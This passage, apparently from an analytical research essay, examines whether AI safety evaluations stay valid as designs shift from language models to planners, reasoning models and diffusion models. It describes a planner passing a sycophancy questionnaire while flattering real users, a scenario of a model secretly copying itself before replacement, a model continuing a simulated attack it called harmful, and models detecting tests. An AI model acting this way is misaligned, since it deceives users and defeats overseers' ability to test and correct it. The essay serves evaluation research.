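| **How would a tester get its best?** | More passes through the network | More plans, longer plans and a suitable cost function | More experience and a suitable reward | Unknown; perhaps years of training |
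| **What could a tester see?** | The answer but no readable reasoning | Actions, and perhaps predictions if the developer decodes them | Actions and measured results | Actions, and whatever it chooses to tell people |

The claim that evaluations transfer "without modification" fits latent reasoning best, because the tasks, interface and scoring could all stay the same. For a world-model planner, the claim holds only for the general idea of giving a system a task and checking the result.

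A planner might give testers better access in one respect, because its cost function is a separate part that a developer could show them. In the cup example, testers could then have read the breakage penalty directly. But in Silver and Sutton's proposal, the reward function may itself be a neural network that changes with the user's feedback, and its weights would be no easier to read than a language model's.

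### A sycophancy questionnaire for two systems

Suppose a tester asks a language model and a world-model planner, "A user has written a business plan with a serious flaw and is clearly hoping for praise. Would you (A) point out the flaw or (B) praise the plan?" The planner has a language component that lets it read the question and choose a letter. Both choose A.

For the language model, this answer is some evidence, because the network that picks the letter also writes the replies to real users, and much the same training shaped both. Suppose that, in past tests, 90% of honest models but only 30% of sycophantic ones chose A. If half of all models are honest and half are sycophantic, then out of 100 models, 45 honest and 15 sycophantic ones would choose A. The answer raises the chance that this model is honest from 50% to 75%.

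The planner reaches its answer differently. Suppose it chooses the action with the highest value of

value = the listener's satisfaction now + *w* × the later success of the business

where *w* is the weight that training has given to later success. With a real user, it predicts the following:

| | Satisfaction now | Later success | Value if *w* = 0.5 | Value if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the flaw | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
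| Praise the plan | 9 | 2 | 10 | 13 |

The planner flatters the user with *w* = 0.5 but not with *w* = 2. The behavior changes at *w* = 5/6 (about 0.83), where the values 4 + 8*w* and 9 + 2*w* are equal.

The questionnaire can't distinguish between these two planners. There is no business that could succeed or fail, so only the listener's satisfaction counts, and the listener is now a tester who wants to hear A. Both planners predict this and choose A. A sycophantic planner passes because it tells people what they want to hear. Since both kinds of planner give the same answer, the chance that this one is honest stays at 50%.

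A tester could do better by giving the planner an actual business plan and an eager user, and recording its reply. The planner with *w* = 0.5 would then flatter the user, provided it did not recognise the test. But one conversation would not be enough. If the flaw were twice as serious, so that honesty improved later success by 12 points instead of 6, honesty would gain 0.5 × 12 = 6 points and lose only 5 points of satisfaction, so the same planner would point out the flaw. It would therefore get a perfect score on a test that used only serious flaws, even though it flatters users about moderate ones.

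The numbers are invented, and a real planner might use very different criteria, but the example shows how a score can lose its meaning even when the software works correctly. The harness would record the letter A for both systems, but that letter would be useful evidence about only one of them.

### Instructions, computers and hybrids

Defenders of the tests can reply that a system like this planner would be of little use without language, as Caleb Biddulph argued in a reply to Herd's *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?* (2025). SIMA, an agent that learned mainly from real-time video, still had to learn to understand instructions in ordinary language. AlphaProof works in a formal mathematical language, but its developers started from Google's language model Gemini. Biddulph expects later formal systems to benefit from starting with a language model too.

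There are good commercial reasons to think he is right. Customers will want to tell a system what to do, and most office work is done on computers designed for people. Any system that can accept an instruction, use a computer and submit a file can take METR's software tasks, however it works internally. Herd thinks language-model agents are the most likely route to powerful AI, but accepts that it might come from an approach that does not rely on training on text, or does not use neural networks at all. Even such a system would probably have to learn some way of taking instructions.

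Hybrids may also make the change more gradual. Developers could replace a transformer's layers with new kinds over several versions, until it is unclear whether the model is still a transformer. Testers could then compare each version with the one before, instead of facing a completely unfamiliar system.

Whether a hybrid makes safety tests more reliable depends on what its language model does. Silver and Sutton mention designs in which a language model helps choose each action during planning. By questioning that language model, testers would at least be examining something that affects what the system does. But a household robot might use its language model only to turn "tidy the kitchen" into a goal and leave the rest to a planner. If a tester asks whether the robot would ever throw a cup, the language model may sincerely answer no, but it has no influence on the planner, which could still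 throw one. Because the robot gives familiar answers, testers could think they understand it better than a robot that can't talk.

In *307th's Shortform*, 307th considers it lucky that language models can talk long before they are capable enough to take over. This has let testers practise on weak models that answer questions and follow instructions. An AI that learned to pursue goals before it learned language would give testers less time to practise with the methods they know best.

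### From ability to disposition

The argument about instructions and computers works much better for tests of capability than for tests of propensity. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in its behaviour. For example, a model may know how to help someone build a biological weapon and still refuse to do so. A correct proof or a working program demonstrates capability whatever produced it, but a good answer about a moral dilemma shows at most that the system can give such answers, not how it tends to behave.

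Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a language model's answers to a questionnaire predict the behaviour even of an agent built on the same model. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation would instead find a chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy, an email that mentions the update among other news, and a folder of deployment instructions. Nobody would point out the opportunity or offer two options, so the agent would have to notice the opportunity, think of copying itself and carry out the steps.

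Answering a questionnaire differs from acting as an agent in what the model receives, what it can do, how the situation responds and how the model processes it all. A tester who infers an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire assumes that none of these differences matters much. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case against this assumption preliminary and say that the question is still open. But Claude Mythos 5 showed such a gap. It usually acknowledged the harm when AISI asked about its attack, yet it continued the attack in simulation. If putting a language model inside a scaffold can make its actions differ this much from its answers, there is little reason to trust the same questions to predict the behaviour of a system that selects its actions in another way.

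Tests of real conduct apply better to other kinds of AI, but they still rely on knowledge about the kind of system being tested. Suppose an agent behaves well in 300 randomly chosen situations. If it misbehaved in 1% of such situations, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, whether the agent is a language model, a planner or a person. But this result covers only the kind of situation sampled. To predict behaviour in other kinds, the tester needs to know how such systems generalise. Testers often get this wrong for language models even after years of experience with them, and they have no experience with general-purpose planners.

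When testers evaluate a new kind of AI, they can learn more from bad results than from good ones. If a planner deceives a simulated user, the tester learns that it can deceive and sometimes does, even without a theory of how the planner works. The tester learns much less if the planner never deceives anyone in the test.

The natural representation hypothesis helps only a little with this. Suppose it is true, and a planner and a language model trained on the same world share nearly all their concepts. They would probably have similar knowledge, and techniques for reading one system's internals might work on the other. But they could still behave differently. The two robots in the cup example had identical world models, yet one threw the cup and the other didn't, so shared concepts don't guarantee similar behavior.

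## How much one survived change can tell us about a larger one

Outside testers have no general-purpose planner or brain-like AI to examine, so any forecast about testing one has to draw on past changes in AI. The shift to reasoning models is the latest and best documented of these. Which forecasts it can support depends on the form of the argument and on how fundamental the shift was.

### Three arguments, step by step

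In its simplest form, the robust position is this:

1. A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs.
2. A change to a system's internal workings cannot break a test that does not use them.
3. Future AI systems will still take inputs and produce outputs.
4. So black-box tests will work on future AI systems.

None of these steps involves reasoning models. The argument was just as strong or as weak in 2020, and the history since then only illustrates it.

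The weak point in the argument for the robust position is the word "work". The premises show that a tester can run the test on any new system whose inputs and outputs have a form the test can handle, but not that the score will mean the same thing. A program that stored the answers to every past AIME problem would get full marks on those problems and fail on any new one. Testers can catch such a program by writing new problems, but they can never try every situation, so they also rely on what they know about how that kind of system generalises. The robust position's conclusion follows only if a given score is evidence of the same ability or tendency in the new system as in the old. That further premise is about how the system works, which the argument was supposed to leave out.

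The shallow-change position needs less:

1. Surviving a change shows that a test can do without whatever the change altered.
2. Reasoning models altered little that the tests rely on.
3. So the tests' survival shows little about changes that alter more.

This argument is valid, and only its second premise is open to much dispute. Its conclusion is about how strong the evidence is, so predicting that the tests will fail on a different system requires a further claim.

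The fragility position does predict trouble:

1. The move to reasoning models was a modest change.
2. It still forced testers to repair their scoring, their elicitation and their access.
3. A larger change will force at least as many repairs.
4. So the tests will need more repair next time, perhaps more than testers can manage before a release.

The third premise treats changes in AI as if they could all be measured on a single scale of size. It also leaves out the fixes that testers keep from one change to the next. A test harness that can already delete a reasoning trace and count unfinished answers will not need those fixes again.

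### Where reasoning models sit on the family tree

Scott Alexander sketched a family tree of AI in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The main steps are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the large language model in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and test-time compute (the approach behind reasoning models) in 2024.

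The list groups reasoning models with the transformer and deep learning, but they are the youngest branch on the tree, having split off from the chatbots of 2022. The AI that Yann LeCun expects would share only deep learning with today's language models, so it would split off near 2010. Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, expects AI that combines deep learning with something else, which would be even more distant.

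Experiments with repeated attempts also suggest that the change was small. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models a set number of attempts at each mathematics problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained to reason did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models consistently caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds.

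If a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, it will nearly always fail on a single try, but its chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Training that raises the 2% to 60% greatly raises the usual single-try score without enabling the model to solve any new problems. Some of the base models' late successes may be lucky guesses, though, and the finding may not hold for every kind of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard methods often don't expand the set of problems a model can solve, because the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. It argues that a suitable curriculum can expand that set.

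### When the next large change might come

Alexander drew the tree to estimate how soon another advance of each size might arrive. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for processes that nobody understands well, which holds that a thing will on average last about as long again as it already has. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he explains it with two geysers. If one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago, a visitor who knows nothing else should expect only the second to erupt within the hour. His figures fit a simple formula:

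chance of a change within *t* years = *t* / (*t* + *a*)

Here *a* is the number of years since the last change. The chance is one half when *t* equals *a*, and one quarter when *t* is a third of *a*. The last two rows of the table are Alexander's estimates from 2026, and the first row comes from applying the same formula to reasoning models.

| A change as large as | Last one | Even chance within | One-in-four chance within |
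|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months |
| The transformer and language model | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 5 years |

Each row depends on a single date. Dating the era of language models from the chatbots of 2022 instead of the transformer would shorten the even-chance estimate from nine years to four. Alexander thinks the next advance will probably come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. The figures are still good enough to show that a safety policy written to last five years has a fair chance of being applied to a system its authors did not have in mind.

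Alexander's point about scaling matters more to testers than the dates. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, most of which went into scaling up. Developers already have the computing power now, so they could make a new design large and capable soon after its invention. Testers had years to practise on weak language models, but they might have only months with the next kind of system.

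### Depth for engineers and depth for testers

Alexander's tree measures how much of the engineering two systems share, but testers care about how much of what their tests rely on has changed. A small change in engineering can alter much of what the tests rely on, and a large change can leave most of it intact.

Mamba-2 is a language model that does without attention, the transformer's central mechanism, which gives a model access to every earlier token. It keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. Engineers consider this a fundamental change, but testing the model did not require new benchmarks. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) reports its results on standard tasks, which its developers ran with EleutherAI's harness.

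*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) found that Mamba models matched or beat transformers on many tasks but did worse on MMLU when five solved examples came before each question. They also did worse at looking up a number in a phone book. Both tasks require a model to copy from its prompt or learn from it. MMLU scores, which people read as a measure of knowledge, therefore also depended on this skill. People had little reason to notice this while every leading model was a transformer.

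Diffusion language models are a bigger change than reasoning models. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, so they have no exact left-to-right probability for an answer such as "Madrid". *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still ran them in EleutherAI's harness. It estimated the missing probabilities by random sampling for three of the models, and for two others it blanked out the whole answer and scored it in one pass.

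Reasoning models were a small engineering change that sometimes had a large effect on evaluations. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) examined whether models keep or withdraw their answers, as a sign of confidence. DeepSeek V3.2 withdrew 6.7% of its correct answers, while R1, a reasoning model, withdrew 94.6%. In contrast, a reasoning version of one Qwen model kept more of its answers than the ordinary version. These are only two pairs of models, and the DeepSeek pair differs in more than reasoning. But a tester who had learned from chat models what a withdrawn answer means would have misread both reasoning models.

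| Change | For engineers | For testers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a running summary (Mamba-2) | A new core for the network | Same harness and tasks |
| Left-to-right writing to diffusion | A new way to produce text | A new way to score answer options |
| Chat to reasoning | More training of the same network | New extraction rules and budgets, and disputes over hidden traces |
| Fixed weights to continual learning | Possibly a modest addition | Results that go out of date |

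This undermines the fragility position's third premise as stated. A larger change forces more repairs only if it changes more of what the tests use. Alexander's dates are therefore also a poor guide to when testers will have difficulty, because a developer could cause them serious trouble next year with a small design change, such as moving the reasoning out of text.

### A worked example with odds

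Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a survived change should alter someone's opinion. Take two views. On the robust view, the tests survive almost any change in AI. On the rival view, they survive only changes that leave the main features of language models alone. Suppose a person starts out thinking the two equally likely. The evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of the chances that each view gave to what happened:

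new odds = old odds × (chance of survival on the robust view / chance of survival on the rival view)

All the numbers below are invented.

| | After a shallow change | After a deep change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival on the robust view | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of survival on the rival view | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 1.12 | 4.5 |
| Probability of the robust view, starting from 50% | 53% | 82% |

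On both views, the tests were likely to survive a shallow change, so their survival hardly favours either view. The tests would have to survive 14 such changes, each an independent trial, to provide as much evidence as surviving one deep change.

We can use the same numbers to forecast whether the tests will survive the next deep change. Before any evidence, the person puts the chance at 55%, halfway between 0.90 and 0.20. Surviving the shallow change raises it to 0.53 × 0.90 + 0.47 × 0.20, or about 57%. Surviving one deep change instead would raise it to 77%.

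Failure would have been much more informative than success. The chance that the tests would fail in a shallow change was 0.05 under the robust view and 0.15 under the rival view, so a failure would have cut the probability of the robust view from 50% to 25%. The tests survived, which supports the robust view only slightly.

A defender of the tests could object that 0.85 reflects hindsight, and that a fair-minded person in 2024 might have said 0.5. That would raise the probability of the robust view to 66%. But the calculation still assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as survival, and that the person would also have heard about the tests that failed.

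### Whether a rebuilt test is the same test

Testers can always rebuild a test and keep its name. ARC-AGI went from puzzles to games, and METR replaced many of its tasks. If every such case counts as survival, almost every test will survive.

In a less obvious case, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports scores for a diffusion model called iLLaDA on HellaSwag and other multiple-choice tests. The researchers scored each option by the model's confidence, using a rule that they say "is not a likelihood estimate". They chose it because it did better on these tests than a likelihood bound. The tests have the same names and questions as they do for a transformer, but the scoring rule is different, so part of any gap between the two models may come from the rule.

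Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we can't assume this even between two language models. For example, extra training on legal questions raises a model's MMLU score, but it would be absurd to say that the model had become more intelligent in general. The assumption is even weaker between a language model and a system that isn't one.

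Testers can deal with much of this by running old and new systems on the same version of a test. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and the organisers changed the exact categories in both 2011 and 2012 (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The winning error rate fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won. The new categories could explain some of that drop, but they cannot explain why AlexNet beat the 2012 runner-up by about ten percentage points on the same photographs (*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, 2019).

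### Tests that dropped out of sight

ImageNet survived a deep change in AI without repairs to its scoring, but people know about it because it lasted, so its survival does not automatically count as the evidence needed in the worked example. If someone picks a test because it survived, the chance of seeing survival is 1 on both views, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The same problem affects ARC-AGI and, to a lesser degree, every familiar test in the record of reasoning models.

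Many tests do not last. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a 2022 count of 3,765 language and vision benchmarks with at least one reported result. Only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. Most of the others were probably unpopular or new, and the count does not show how many fell out of use because AI had changed.

Studies of benchmarks tend to leave out tests that a change in AI has broken, for sensible reasons. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model tests to find out when they stop distinguishing the best models. They found 190 benchmarks in developers' reports but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, and they dropped tests with unclear scoring or without up-to-date results. Of the final 60, 29 had largely stopped distinguishing the top models.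 The study is informative about how successful tests wear out, but its selection rules would have removed most of the broken ones.

Akhtar and colleagues also point out that a change can make a test useful again. If all the leading models get similar low scores, the test may look useless until a new type of model does better on it. So a researcher who follows only the tests in use can miss revivals as well as failures. A fairer study would list every test that developers used in the year before o1 and track what happened to each.

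A further complication is that ImageNet results helped determine which technology replaced the old one. Nobody entered a deep-learning system in 2010 or 2011. The only one entered in 2012 won, and by 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. LeCun and two other founders of the field have said that most researchers had neglected such networks until the 2012 contest. A design that did badly on the test might never have attracted much interest. Something similar happened with reasoning models, which developers trained on problems with checkable answers.

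This selection supports the robust position, because the next kind of AI will probably also win acceptance by doing well on existing tests. It offers no reassurance about safety, since developers have no comparable reason to choose designs whose behaviour is easy to test. ImageNet's later history is more ordinary, in that models came to make fewer errors than people. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a human error rate of about 5% on the task and a winning error rate of 2.25% in 2017, the year the organisers retired the classification contest.

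### Failures that nobody notices

Lun Wang argued in 2026 that evaluations rest on the assumption that the next model will be a stronger version of the last, and that they fail silently when it is something else. A tester can see that something is wrong when a test crashes, but not when it returns a low, believable score.

Safety testing is exposed to this because testers often look for an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says this method assumes that the easier ability is necessary for the dangerous one, that the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to fall inside it, and that testers keep track of everything that makes models more capable, including changes of architecture. Suppose that every language model able to break into a company network could first solve 60% of a set of small hacking puzzles,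 so testers made 60% their warning threshold. A new kind of system might solve only 20% and still be able to break in, perhaps because it learned on real networks and never saw a puzzle.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could keep track of architectural changes if developers had to report them honestly. They are more doubtful that evaluators can forecast models' abilities, because evaluators have no track record of doing so and may see few generations of models before dangerous ones arrive.

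The move to reasoning models offers a partial answer, because testers noticed several failures of this kind and repaired them:

- METR's staff doubted o1-preview's mediocre scores because its written reasoning looked better than its results.
- EleutherAI found that its harness had accepted badly configured tests of reasoning models without an error message, and made it reject them.
- Testers first saw a model spontaneously suspect a test when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the suspicion down in its reasoning. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* puts this at perhaps 1 or 2% of cases.
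- METR discovered that its curve-fitting program favoured shallow curves, which made strong models look better and weak ones worse. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The fourth error was silent in the way Wang describes, because every horizon looked plausible, though it had nothing to do with reasoning. METR also found that the formula would have cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 9 if the model had performed better by solving every task shorter than 15 minutes.

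These repairs are evidence that such failures don't always go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that testers would notice the next ones. EleutherAI and METR found their errors by checking software, which they could do for any kind of AI. The first and third discoveries depended on text that a person could read, which a planner or a model that reasons in numbers might not produce. The list also has survivorship bias, because it can include only failures that someone has noticed.

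### What each position predicts

The three positions lead to different expectations about the next change, and some results would count against each of them.

| Position | Prediction for the next change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Existing tests run with small adjustments, and their scores agree with what the system does in real use | A system that does badly on the tests and turns out to be highly capable, or behaves well on them and badly in use |
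| Shallow change | Trouble depends on whether the system still uses text, keeps its weights fixed and reasons readably | Heavy repairs for a system that keeps all three, or hardly any for one that drops them |
| Fragility | The first scores are misleading, and repairs take longer and need more help from the developer than they did for reasoning models | First scores that hold up under later, more thorough tests |

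Mamba-2 and the diffusion models give some support to the shallow-change position. Both changed the network a great deal but kept written questions, written answers and fixed weights, and testers had to make few or no repairs to their evaluations. Neither became a leading system, so nobody has examined them as closely as o1.

The robust and fragility positions differ most clearly on how accurate a new system's first scores will be, which is easy to check later. With METR's standard scaffold, o1 scored about half as high as it did with a tailored one. If a very different system's first scores need only a small correction, that would support the robust position. A correction much larger than o1's would support the fragility position, but it would be found only if someone kept testing the system for long enough.
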